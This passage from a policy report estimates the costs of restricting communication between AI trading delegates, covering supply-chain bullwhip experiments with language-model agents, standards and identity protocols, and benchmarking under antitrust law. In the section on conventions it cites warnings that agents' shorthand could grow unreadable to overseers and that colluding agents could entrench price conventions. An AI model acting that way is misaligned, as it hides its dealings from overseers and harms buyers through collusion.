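Sharing saves about £40 a week, or 11 per cent of these costs. The manufacturer saves nothing in this model, although its delegate would have to receive the retailer's data and pass it on. Most of the saving goes to the mill, which may not use the marketplace. A designer who asks only the marketplace's participants what a ban would cost them may therefore miss most of the loss.

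The estimate could be too low or too high. With the exact ratios instead of the cautious ones, the saving doubles to about £80. If a shortage costs £4.50 a unit instead of £1.00, the cautious saving rises from £40 to £64. The table also leaves out overtime, idle machinery and rushed deliveries. The estimate could be too high because it treats every swing as a surprise, when a mill with years of records could predict some of them. If the designer wants to count harm to shoppers, *c_u* must include their loss when the shelf is empty as well as the seller's lost profit.

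These figures estimate the cost of losing data about past sales. A forecast of an unusual season can be worth much more, because the manufacturer can't get it by averaging past weeks. Suppose the manufacturer's estimate of November demand has a standard deviation of 2,000 heaters without the retailer's forecast and 1,200 with it. If a missed sale costs £15 and an unsold heater £5, the same formula gives a cost of about £6.36 per heater of standard deviation. Blocking that one forecast would then cost about £5,100.

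### Experiments on sharing stock data

Researchers usually study the bullwhip effect with the *beer game*, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each period, every player decides how much to order from the next firm up the supply chain. Deliveries take several periods to arrive, and both unsold stock and unfilled orders cost money.

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue removed all four of Lee and colleagues' causes from the game. Players knew the distribution of customer demand, prices stayed constant, and nobody had to batch orders or compete for scarce stock. The bullwhip effect persisted, partly because players failed to count goods they had ordered but not yet received and ordered them again. When players could see one another's inventory, the swings shrank but did not disappear.

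Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, report a much larger effect for language-model agents. They ran a four-firm chain for 24 periods, first with each agent seeing only its own position, then also its supplier's stock, backlog and lead time. Sharing this information cut the variance of the manufacturer's orders by 99.3 per cent when agents were told to avoid shortages at all costs, and by 94 per cent when they were told to balance the two kinds of cost.

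The 99 per cent figure reflects the poor starting point more than the value of sharing. With cautious agents, the variance of the manufacturer's orders was about 54,000 times that of customer demand without sharing, and still 378 times with it. In one round with cautious agents, customers had last asked for 2 units, yet the retailer ordered 12, the wholesaler 60, the distributor 112 and the manufacturer 256. Few firms would let an agent keep ordering this way. When Wang and colleagues told agents to keep stock low, sharing made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders more variable, though it still made the manufacturer's less variable. They measured order variance instead of cost, and do not state how many times they ran each chain.

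Other tests of sharing stock data give weaker or mixed results. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated Croson and Donohue's comparison with eleven language models, none of them a dedicated reasoning model. In the main results, only two of the eleven reproduced the human improvement, though an appendix reports a significant improvement for a third. In some chains, firms near the factory caused large swings even when those nearer the customer used the shared data well.

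Zhao and colleagues found the bullwhip effect in all five models they tested. In one comparison, giving a Qwen-2.5 agent information about its partners cut the effect, measured as a ratio of standard deviations, from 13.78 to 4.45. GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but only because the agents started copying one another's orders. Steady orders can still be the wrong size, so a designer should measure costs as well as variance.

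### Experiments on sharing demand and plans

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of sharing customer demand data, in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. A central program told all four agents what customers were buying that week but made no decisions for them. Total costs fell by 7 per cent for Qwen-3 4B, 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick and 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The 11 per cent from the worked example lies within this range, although the two supply chains differ. These figures are more useful for a first estimate than Wang and colleagues' 99 per cent because they measure cost.

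More data did not always help. A five-week demand history with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Data on stock and deliveries in transit helped little and often worsened the bullwhip effect. A restriction that blocks messages containing such data may therefore cause no loss.

A ban also does less harm if the firms have another way to prevent extreme orders. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, which cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent without any sharing. Adding shared demand data then saved less than 1 per cent more for GPT-5 mini, but another 14 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. However, choosing the budget can itself require demand data. In one set of tests, Long and colleagues set it at twice total customer demand, which a supplier cut off from sales data would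 have to guess.

Some of the variation in agents' orders does not come from missing information, so sharing demand data cannot remove it. When Long and colleagues repeated the same game with constant customer demand, the orders still differed from run to run, especially at the factory end. Training one model on the costs of the whole chain sharply reduced the variation, and the trained agents needed no shared data while operating. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs made the chain perform worse than with no training. Firms that want the better result must therefore pool cost information during training, even if their agents never exchange messages afterwards.

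Variation between runs also makes it harder to measure how much a restriction raises costs. GPT-5 mini's total cost in a 25-week game had a standard deviation of 45 per cent of its mean. Comparing 30 runs with sharing to 30 without would therefore leave a standard error of about 12 per cent of the mean on the difference, so a true saving of 18 per cent from sharing could easily look like chance. A designer would need about 160 runs of each to reduce the standard error to 5 per cent.

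*Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests a richer kind of message, in which agents tell their neighbours how their decisions would change if conditions changed. A retailer might report that it would order 15 more units if demand rose by 10 per cent, and that the current spike looked temporary. The protocol combines these reports into shared targets that guide the next round of orders.

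In a 20-round beer game in which customer demand doubled in round four, the protocol cut total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, or by 42 per cent. Orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. However, agents in the comparison group could already send one another their orders and reasons in free text. The 42 per cent is therefore the gain from a better kind of message, and the experiment does not show how much a ban on all messages would raise costs. Chopra and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and ran each set-up only three to five times.

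Shared information can raise costs. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, gave all four firms in a chain the same warning that a port might close for three days. Average demand was 4 units a day, so a 50 per cent chance of closure justified about 6 extra units of stock at the importer. The language-model agents ordered up to about four times as much extra stock as a conventional chain that used this rule. Most of them also stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler, which the port did not supply directly. The warnings raised average costs for all four language models, significantly for two of them, while the best conventional policy saved money. If agents overreact like this, it is better to improve how they use the warning than to block it, because blocking it would also take it away from firms that use it well.

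All of these chains had a single firm at each level, and the agents were generally told to keep the whole chain's costs down, so they had little reason to lie. A real buyer may exaggerate its forecast to secure supply. Zhang and colleagues also repeated a 2011 experiment in which a manufacturer with a private forecast sends its supplier a report that the supplier can't verify. Standard theory predicts that the supplier will ignore the report. In the original study, which used human players, manufacturers' reports tended to follow their true forecasts, and suppliers built more capacity when the reports were higher. Ten of the eleven language models reproduced both results. Forecasts shared between trading partners can therefore be useful without being fully honest, but a designer should expect smaller savings than in a game where everyone has the same goal.

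### The leak through a common supplier

The experiments have only one retailer in each chain, so they cannot measure the risk that a supplier passes one retailer's plans to another. In the heater market, a retailer that intends to undercut its rivals in November has to order extra stock in October. If the manufacturer's delegate reveals the larger order, the rivals learn about the price cut before it happens.

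Such a leak could hold a cartel together. If the other members see a seller's stock order and respond at once, *k* in the earlier calculation (the number of periods before they notice a price cut) falls to zero, and undercutting is unprofitable however little the seller cares about future profit. Rivals that compete normally would be more likely to respond to news of the order by cutting their own prices or ordering more stock. The leak is therefore most dangerous where a few retailers already charge similar prices and watch one another closely.

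A ban on forecasts only partly closes this channel, because the manufacturer still sees the orders and can leak those instead. A forecast gives the manufacturer earlier notice, but only by a week or two if it is sent in late September and retailers must place their November orders by early October anyway. The marketplace should weigh that extra notice against the savings from better planning, and it needs a rule against passing on customers' orders whether or not it allows forecasts.

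Stock data sent in the other direction can leak too. Wang and colleagues let each firm see its supplier's total backlog, which was harmless because there was only one customer at each level. With two retailers, each could work out the other's backlog from the total, just as it could from a two-firm average. Each retailer mainly needs to know when its own order will arrive, so the manufacturer can give it a delivery date and keep the total private.

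Firms further up the chain need even less detail. The element maker can plan from the combined sales of all four retailers, so the manufacturer doesn't have to pass on any single retailer's figures. If the retailers don't trust the manufacturer to add up the figures, a trusted intermediary could do it.

### Messages that a crude filter would stop

A filter that blocks messages solely because they contain private, firm-specific or forward-looking content will stop many of the messages that reduce the bullwhip effect. The table gives examples from the heater market, each with a condition that would make it safer to allow.

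| Message | What it helps to prevent | Why a crude filter stops it | Condition for allowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer's weekly sales, sent to its manufacturer | The manufacturer mistakes restocking for demand | The data are private and specific to one firm | The manufacturer keeps each retailer's data separate |
| "We expect to need 12,000 heaters in November" | Empty shelves in November | It concerns the future | Only staff and delegates who plan production and delivery can see it |
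| "This week's spike is temporary" | The manufacturer builds for a trend that does not exist | It reveals something about a future promotion | It gives no price or promotion details |
| "If demand rises by 10 per cent, we will order 15 more" | The supplier has no capacity ready | A conditional plan looks like a signal to a rival | It goes to a supplier and concerns quantities only |
| "Your order will arrive two weeks late" | The retailer panics and orders twice | It reveals a limit on capacity | It covers only the recipient's own order |
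| "Our last order should have read 120, not 1,200" | A typing error travels up the chain | The format has no field for corrections | It refers to an order already on record |

The conditional order helps a supplier prepare, but a retailer that told a rival how its prices would respond to the rival's would be inviting collusion. The two messages could have almost the same grammar, so a filter that judges wording alone is likely to misjudge one.

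A fixed format with fields for product, quantity and delivery week would let agents share a forecast but not a note that a spike is temporary. The marketplace could add a yes-or-no field for that, and another for corrections. Some loss would probably remain, because Chopra and colleagues found that their protocol achieved lower costs by combining agents' written explanations than by combining numbers alone.

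## Estimating the loss when agents cannot agree on standards

A field for the delivery week helps only if both sides mean the same thing by "delivery". If the manufacturer counts heaters as delivered when they leave the factory, and the retailer counts them when they reach its warehouse, the shelves can be empty even though both delegates did what they agreed to do. A *standard* settles such questions once for everyone who uses it.

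### What a standard does for delegates

A shared vocabulary fixes what words mean. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's agreement define terms such as "place order" and "authorise payment", so that two delegates do not commit their principals to different deals. A message protocol sets out how delegates find and contact each other. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, each agent publishes an *agent card* describing what it can do and how to reach it. Identity credentials let a delegate check whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent is authorised to agree to. A product or safety specification, such as a rule that heaters must switch off when they tip over, lets a buyer's delegate compare products without testing each one.

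Firms without a common protocol have to connect their systems pair by pair. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes supply-chain and finance engineers who had to write new code for every pairing of agent frameworks. Connecting 40 retailers to 50 manufacturers would take 2,000 separate connections, but only 90 implementations of a shared standard. If each connection or implementation costs £2,000, the standard saves about £3.8 million. If coding agents cut that price to £50, it saves £95,500. Cheaper code still doesn't resolve an ambiguous term such as "delivery" unless somebody notices the ambiguity.

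### The coordination game

Suppose a retailer uses order format R and a manufacturer uses format M. Both save money if they use the same format, but each saves more if the other switches. The table gives their monthly savings, with the retailer's first.

| | Manufacturer uses R | Manufacturer uses M |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer uses R | £3,000, £2,000 | £0, £0 |
| Retailer uses M | £0, £0 | £2,000, £3,000 |

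If one delegate can announce "I will use R", the other does best to follow, and together they save £5,000. The announcement needs no proof, because a delegate that wants to match its partner gains nothing by misstating its own format. A pricing delegate, by contrast, may gain by exaggerating demand to a rival.

When the delegates cannot talk, each has to guess. Let *a* be a firm's saving when both use its own format and *b* its saving when both use the other's. If the two sides are in the same position and neither has a reason to expect the other to give way, the equilibrium is for each to insist on its own format with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). They then match with probability

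2ab / (a + b)²

Here each insists on its own format 60 per cent of the time, and they match 48 per cent of the time. The expected joint saving falls from £5,000 to £2,400, a loss of 52 per cent. Each firm expects to save £1,200, less than the £2,000 it would save by accepting the other's format. The loss in this equilibrium is always at least half, and it grows as preferences diverge. With savings of £4,000 and £1,000, it is 68 per cent.

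Those figures are for a single attempt. Delegates that deal every month can try again after a mismatch and keep a format once they share it, but because the format lasts, each side also has more reason to hold out for its own. With a monthly discount factor of 0.90, each insists on its own format about 84 per cent of the time until they match, which happens after an average of 2.7 failed months. The present value of their joint savings falls from £50,000 to about £39,300, a loss of 21 per cent.

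A very small message recovers much of this loss. Suppose both delegates must name a format at the same moment. If they name the same one, they use it, and otherwise they go back to guessing. In the single-attempt game, this raises their chance of matching from 48 to 70 per cent. If one delegate may name a format first, they always match.

The loss also disappears if the marketplace's rules name a default format, because the delegates can then match without exchanging messages. Without a default, the firms need not lose more than the cost of translating between the two formats. A designer therefore needs to know whether a default exists, how long the delegates would take to settle on a format, and what a translator would cost. The calculation leaves out a possible benefit of disagreement, since using two formats may show that one is better.

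### Published standards and conventions that agents develop

People wrote A2A before any delegate used it. Engineers can still meet and write such standards under a ban on messages between delegates. The ban stops delegates at different companies from using a message protocol with each other, but a shared vocabulary still helps them fill in the marketplace's own order form, and a safety specification still helps them choose a heater. The loss in the coordination game arises only when delegates have to choose a format while they are running. Some published standards leave them such choices. For example, A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, includes a procedure for agents to negotiate which protocol version to use.

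Agents can also develop conventions that nobody wrote for them. Reid and colleagues describe AI Village, a shared environment run by the organisation Sage, where agents set up a public code repository through which outside agents could contact them, and revised their conventions when contact went badly. Reid and colleagues also cite Ashery and colleagues, who found that populations of language-model agents settled on common conventions without central direction and developed strong collective biases along the way. A communication restriction would stop delegates from negotiating a convention in messages. If they can see which orders other delegates accept, they might still develop one, but more slowly.

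Losing these conventions also removes some risks. Reid and colleagues warn that agents' shorthand may become unreadable to the people overseeing them, and that colluding agents could shape conventions that newcomers then take as given. For example, a habit of rounding every price up to the next £5 could pass for a formatting rule. A designer therefore has good reason to count the loss of an unwritten convention as smaller than the loss of a published standard that saves the same amount.

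The two kinds are becoming harder to tell apart by who wrote them. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on servers that offer tools to agents. The share of these servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. A restriction meant to keep people in charge of standards should therefore depend on who approves a standard, since an agent may well have drafted it.

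### Current work on protocols and identity

Most of the industry has already chosen its standards for messages. The Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025 under the non-profit Linux Foundation, hosts both A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A in August 2025. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

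Standards for shopping agents are less settled. Google and Shopify developed the Universal Commerce Protocol with several large retailers, while OpenAI and the payments company Stripe sponsor the Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, no single protocol covers a full purchase across the web.

Identity is the least settled part. In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) finds many competing ways to verify an agent's identity and authority, and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the gap, but he compares download and development data instead of relying on announcements. The most downloaded option, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent making a request but does not establish whom the agent acts for or what that principal authorised. A manufacturer needs to know both before it accepts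 an order for 12,000 heaters.

Several public and technical bodies are working on the problem:

- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agent identity in several sessions at its 127th meeting. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that one discussion concerned the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one running copy of it.
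- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (2026) gives the risk of a "fragmented ecosystem" as a reason. That month Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published a draft concept paper for comment.
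- The World Wide Web Consortium, ISO, IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and others are also writing AI standards. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026), the comparison of the Consortium's work with the IETF's turns up less direct duplication than one might expect.

Reid and colleagues identify gaps in these efforts. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google adopt different identity standards, no institution is clearly responsible for making them work together. The technical standards for decentralised credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues such credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential has been withdrawn, so current systems make credentials expire quickly,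 which works poorly for long-running agents.

A restriction on further discussion would therefore cause little loss where A2A already provides a default, and much more in identity, where firms have no default. It could also make collusion harder to police, because a marketplace cannot trace a suspicious message to a principal without reliable identities. But Flanagan warns that identifiers could let services link a person's activities across contexts. In the heater market, a retailer's rivals could use them to work out which suppliers the retailer's delegate has approached.

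### How firms have abused standard-setting

In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep competing plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, which many US state and local governments adopt as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code, paid for them to attend its annual meeting, and told them how to vote. The proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. The association found that the companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. The Supreme Court still held that the campaign was not political lobbying immune from antitrust law, and it let the verdict against Allied Tube stand.

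A company can hide a patent that a standard requires until an industry has built products around the standard, then demand far more for it than it could have beforehand. Qualcomm took part in the group that developed the H.264 video standard but did not disclose two relevant patents, and it later sued Broadcom for infringing them. In *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (2008), a federal appeals court held that Qualcomm had breached a duty to disclose the patents and could not enforce them against products that complied with H.264.

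That was a patent ruling, and hidden patents are harder to attack under antitrust law. The same year, in *Rambus v. FTC*, another appeals court overturned a finding that the chip designer Rambus had monopolised markets by concealing patents from a memory-chip standards body. The Federal Trade Commission had not shown that disclosure would have led the body to choose a different technology. The court also criticised the body's disclosure policy as vague.

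Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel worked through their trade association on a plan to make washing powder less harmful to the environment, partly by selling it in more concentrated form. The European Commission found in 2011 that they had used these talks to coordinate prices, for example by agreeing not to lower them when packs became smaller. It fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315 million. Henkel, which had revealed the cartel, paid nothing. The plan was legitimate and did not require the companies to discuss prices.

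### Safeguards that an agent forum could adopt

European law favours standards that firms develop through a fair and open process, keep voluntary as far as possible, and let outsiders use on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) discusses these conditions for cooperation among AI developers, but they apply to standards generally. In the United States, a 2004 statute directs courts to judge standards bodies under the rule of reason and limits damages for bodies that register with the authorities. It does not protect the companies taking part or cover price-fixing.

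*Open membership* is easy to abuse when the members are agents. The steel companies had to recruit 230 people, while one operator could register 230 agents in minutes. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human principals. An agent forum would therefore have to admit and count principals rather than agents, which requires identity credentials that the industry still lacks. A marketplace that already checks its traders' identities could start sooner than a forum on the open web. A forum may also require technical competence, which Hua and Belfield consider a reasonable condition, and could test for it automatically.

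*Balanced voting* limits any one group's power, even if its members are genuine. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, generally allows no interest group more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. A heater marketplace could reserve seats for retailers, manufacturers and consumer groups. But delegates from all three might run on the same model and share its errors, so people should cast the final votes. Some current protocols are far from balanced. According to xpay's *ACP vs UCP vs AP2*, the founding maintainers of the Agentic Commerce Protocol hold a veto, and Google maintains its Agent Payments Protocol internally.

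Patent disclosure could work better with agents than with engineers, because an agent can check every new draft against a large patent portfolio. But an agent can disclose only what its principal lets it see, so the duty to disclose has to bind the principal. After *Rambus*, the forum should also spell out whether that duty covers pending applications and when disclosure is due.

*Licensing commitments* also have to come from the principal. A delegate could pass on a promise to license patents on fair terms, but its authority to make that promise may have lapsed or never existed. The forum should require the signature of a person with authority and make the promise bind anyone who later buys the patent.

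Preventing a repeat of the washing-powder case requires separating technical discussions from commercial information, as well as good procedure. The forum can use AI delegates that have no access to their principals' prices or sales plans, and it can publish a full record of what they exchange. Withholding commercial information from these delegates is easier than keeping it out of a meeting of human managers. These measures do not prevent every abuse, because a technical proposal can itself restrict competition, as the campaign against plastic conduit did.

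A voluntary standard can also become mandatory in practice without anyone deciding that it should. If every buyer's delegate filters out heaters that lack a certificate, a maker with an equally safe but unusual design loses its customers, much as if the law had banned the product. The forum could avoid this by specifying the result, such as switching off within a set time after tipping over, and accepting any design that achieves it.

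## Estimating the loss when agents cannot compare performance data

A heater maker can't learn from a safety standard whether rivals make the same product more cheaply or with fewer faults. Firms find that out by *benchmarking*, or comparing their own figures with those of similar firms. *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), a submission by the think tank American Action Forum to the US inquiry into new guidance, says that consultants and trade associations survey production, costs, pay and sales for this purpose. A firm that takes part can see whether its wages, defect rates or delivery times are out of line with those of similar firms, and so where to look for improvements.

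### What a comparison is worth

Suppose eight makers each sell 50,000 heaters a year, with return rates of 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 6.0 per cent. The average is 3.25 per cent. Without a benchmark, the maker with the 6 per cent rate may think that rate is normal for heaters. If each return costs £30, matching the average would save it £41,250 a year. If seeing the average leads it to close half the gap, it saves about £20,600 a year, less the cost of fixing the fault.

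Only two other makers are above the average, and closing half their gaps would save them a combined £6,750. Three-quarters of the industry's gain therefore comes from one firm. If a designer asks a typical maker what benchmarking is worth, the maker will say very little.

The loss from a ban includes only the improvements that firms would not have made without comparing data. A retailer that stocks all eight brands can tell the worst maker that its return rate is nearly twice the average, and the maker may learn the same from customer reviews, though more slowly. If the maker takes two years to find out in these ways, the ban costs it about £41,000, and shoppers return 1,375 more faulty heaters.

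Benchmarking can also discourage improvement. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) in the Agri Stats case, discussed below, accepts that shared data can help inefficient firms copy better methods. It adds that firms have less reason to invest in a new method if rivals can quickly imitate it.

### How rivals can use the same table

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, ran benchmarking for nearly all the large American chicken, pork and turkey processors. It took data straight from their accounting systems, audited the figures and sorted them into common categories. The US government sued in 2023, alleging that processors used the reports to raise prices and limit production (complaint reprinted in the Federal Register, *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc*, 2026).

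A weekly sales report showed a processor how its price for a particular cut compared with the national average, where it ranked (fifth out of six, for example), and how much more it would earn by charging the average. A processor near the bottom of the ranking knew that customers would find few cheaper alternatives if it raised its price. Executives at some of the largest processors testified that they could not recall using the reports to lower prices and win customers.

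Production data were also useful, because the number of breeding chicks on farms today helps predict how many chickens will reach the market later. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that expanding made no sense because Agri Stats information showed that nobody else was going to expand.

Auditing a survey makes it more useful for both learning and collusion, because a maker cannot learn from false return rates and a cartel cannot police its members with false sales figures. The choice of figures does more to allow learning without aiding collusion. Firms can infer little about a rival's next price from its return rate, but a great deal from its monthly output. Leaving out prices and output still does not remove every risk. The law firm Steptoe warns that a shared tool fed with rivals' confidential marketing results could steer each firm towards different customers, with much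 the same effect as an agreement to divide the market.

### The arithmetic of averages

If *n* firms report a figure and the survey publishes the average *A*, a firm whose own figure is *x* can work out the average of the others:

(nA − x) / (n − 1)

When only two firms share an average, each can work out the other's exact figure, as noted earlier. If five makers report an average output of 10,000 heaters a month, one that made 8,000 can work out that the other four made 42,000 in total, or 10,500 each on average, but not how much each of them made.

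If four of the five makers pool their figures, they can subtract the sum from the total of 50,000 to get the fifth maker's exact output. An adviser that works for all four can do this without any of them asking. According to the complaint, individual Agri Stats employees often advised several competing processors at the same time. One AI agent could easily do the same.

Overlapping averages create a similar problem. If six makers average 10,000 heaters and five of them average 9,600 in a separate report, the sixth made 12,000. Agri Stats let pork processors query an online database, and an AI agent could run thousands of such queries to find pairs of groups that differ by one firm. A survey that allows queries therefore has to restrict overlapping groups or add noise to the results.

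An average price weighted by sales does little to hide a large firm's price. Suppose a maker knows everyone's market share and knows that all its rivals charge between £50 and £60. If one rival has 70 per cent of the market, the maker has 7.5 per cent and three other rivals have 22.5 per cent between them, the average narrows the large rival's price to a range of about £3. If the large rival had 25 per cent and the maker 18.75 per cent, the average might not narrow the range at all.

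An average alone can be enough to police a small cartel, as explained earlier, but ordinary variation can hide the cheating. Suppose five makers have agreed to produce 10,000 heaters each and one produces 13,000, which raises the average to 10,600. If each maker's output varies independently with standard deviation *s*, a loyal member has to spot an increase of size *c* against a background variation of *s*√(*n* − 1). The ratio is

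c / (s√(n − 1))

With *s* at 1,500, the extra 3,000 heaters equal two standard deviations with two firms, one with five firms and half with 17. The number of other contributors must quadruple to halve the visibility of cheating. The variation averages out over several months, so four months of steady cheating are as visible in the five-firm average as one month is in the two-firm average.

### What happened when prices became public

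In 1993 the Danish competition authority, aiming to increase competition, began publishing the prices that individual firms had actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for those grades rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. They concluded that neither a building boom nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the rise. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, but it is plausible that publication raised prices. Concrete is not transported far, so each region has few sellers, and publication exposed the discounts they had been giving in private.

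In 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website. The scheme started in stages, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2019) compares stations already in it with stations that had not yet joined. Disclosure raised margins by 9 per cent on average, and by less where drivers searched more for prices.

Germany has required petrol stations to report price changes almost immediately since 2013, and apps pass the prices on to drivers. Montag and Winter (2020), in *Price Transparency Against Market Power*, estimated that this cut retail margins by 13 per cent, and by more where local radio also reported the prices. But Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) compared Germany with other European countries and found that petrol and diesel prices rose.

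These results differ partly because of how many buyers use the data and how much rivals learn from it. In Germany and Chile, disclosure worked better where more drivers knew the prices. A petrol station's manager can already read the sign across the road, but a concrete supplier could not see a rival's private discount. Disclosure is therefore most likely to help when it gives buyers information that sellers already have. AI agents that compare every offer before buying could make price disclosure more useful to shoppers, but only for prices that those shoppers could get.

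Agri Stats did the opposite, giving detailed price data to sellers and refusing to sell them to buyers. The government's expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices the reports marked as low as they were to cut prices marked as high. Pork prices fell by up to 14.7 per cent after Agri Stats suspended its pork reports, and turkey prices by up to 13.6 per cent. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 per cent when a bacon report began and fell by about 8.6 per cent when it ended.

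These estimates are large enough to outweigh most plausible gains from benchmarking, but they come from one side of a case that never reached trial. The two largest falls are upper-end figures. Agri Stats also suspended the pork and turkey reports in late 2019, shortly before the pandemic disrupted meat markets, so the results depend on how well Rysman adjusted for that disruption. The bacon results help with this problem because they cover both the start and the end of a report.

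### The old safe harbour for surveys

For nearly thirty years, US firms could design a survey around a published rule. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission wrote it for health care in 1993 and widened it in 1996, and firms in other industries came to rely on it too. The agencies undertook not to challenge a survey of prices or pay, except in extraordinary circumstances, if it met these conditions:

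- A third party, such as a trade association or consultant, managed the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five firms contributed to each published statistic.
- No firm accounted for more than 25 per cent of any statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Nobody could identify an individual firm's prices or pay from the results.

The limits on contributors address the two-firm and dominant-firm problems, but not pooling or overlapping averages. The delay gives less protection against collusion than it appears to. In the earlier example, the £60 floor could hold even if sellers took four months to notice a price cut, and monthly data released after three months would reveal the cut just within that limit.

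The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed that July, before the agencies withdrew their general guidelines. Doha Mekki, then a senior Justice Department official, argued that pricing algorithms had made old data more valuable to competitors. That is a good reason to doubt the three-month rule, but the agencies set no new numbers. The American Action Forum wants them to publish a new minimum number of contributors, a maximum share for each, and a delay that depends on how often the data change.

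### The terms for Agri Stats

Agri Stats settled in May 2026, shortly before trial, without admitting liability. It agreed to follow the proposed terms while the court reviewed them. The settlement treats prices much more strictly than other data:

- Agri Stats must stop its sales reports. Its subsidiary may continue to publish national chicken prices, which anyone can buy.
- It may give a processor that processor's own figures and tell it which quartile it falls in, but not its rank. It may not name the contributors or say how many there are.
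- It may publish totals, averages and an average for each quartile.
- In a report that covers at least half of US sales in its segment, each total or average needs data from at least three processors, with none above 70 per cent. Each quartile average needs at least three plants.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average. Data that reflect a production decision must come at least 90 days after that decision.
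- With limited exceptions, anyone in the United States can buy the reports, on terms no worse than those for processors.

A minimum of three contributors and a 70 per cent cap are much looser than the old safe harbour's minimum of five and 25 per cent cap. The quartile rule counts plants, so one company could own all three plants behind an average. But the old safe harbour was looser in two ways: it allowed surveys of prices and did not require anyone to sell the results to customers.

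The rule on quartiles matters even in a small survey. With eight heater makers, each quartile contains two firms. The average return rate in the worst quartile is 5.0 per cent, so the maker with 6.0 per cent can work out that the other has 4.0 per cent. Under the three-plant rule, if each maker has one plant, the survey needs at least 12 makers to publish quartile averages.

Some of the exceptions show how to keep useful detail. Agri Stats may still share anonymous feed recipes from individual farms or plants if it removes details that could help rivals predict production, such as the animals' ages and weights. It may also reserve some performance measures for firms that contribute data, which gives them a reason to do so, but these measures can cover only animals no longer in production. Before the subsidiary adds a new category of chicken prices, it normally has to show that three meat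 buyers have asked for it, that at least five processors make the product and that none accounts for more than half of the product's sales. A heater marketplace could copy the requirement for buyer requests, since buyers are unlikely to ask for a report that mainly helps sellers raise prices.

Selling the data publicly corrects an imbalance in bargaining, but the Danish authority also published its concrete prices. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, told Agri-Pulse (*Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*) that processors now have an incentive to publish more data themselves, because the settlement does not restrict the use of public data. His organisation, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also objects in *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* that Agri Stats consultants can still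 advise competing processors. The ban on price advice would be hard to enforce in private conversations, but a marketplace could log everything an AI consultant told its clients.

### The terms for RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that the software used competing landlords' confidential data to push rents up. A federal judge approved a settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). That October, a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' class actions over the software (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Morrison Foerster reports that several states' claims were still going ahead in November.

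The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes *runtime operation*, when the software recommends a rent, from *model training*, when RealPage uses data to build the model behind it. At runtime, the software may not use non-public data that RealPage holds about other owners' buildings. The main exception is that if a building has less than two years of its own data and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use such data from a building in another metropolitan area.

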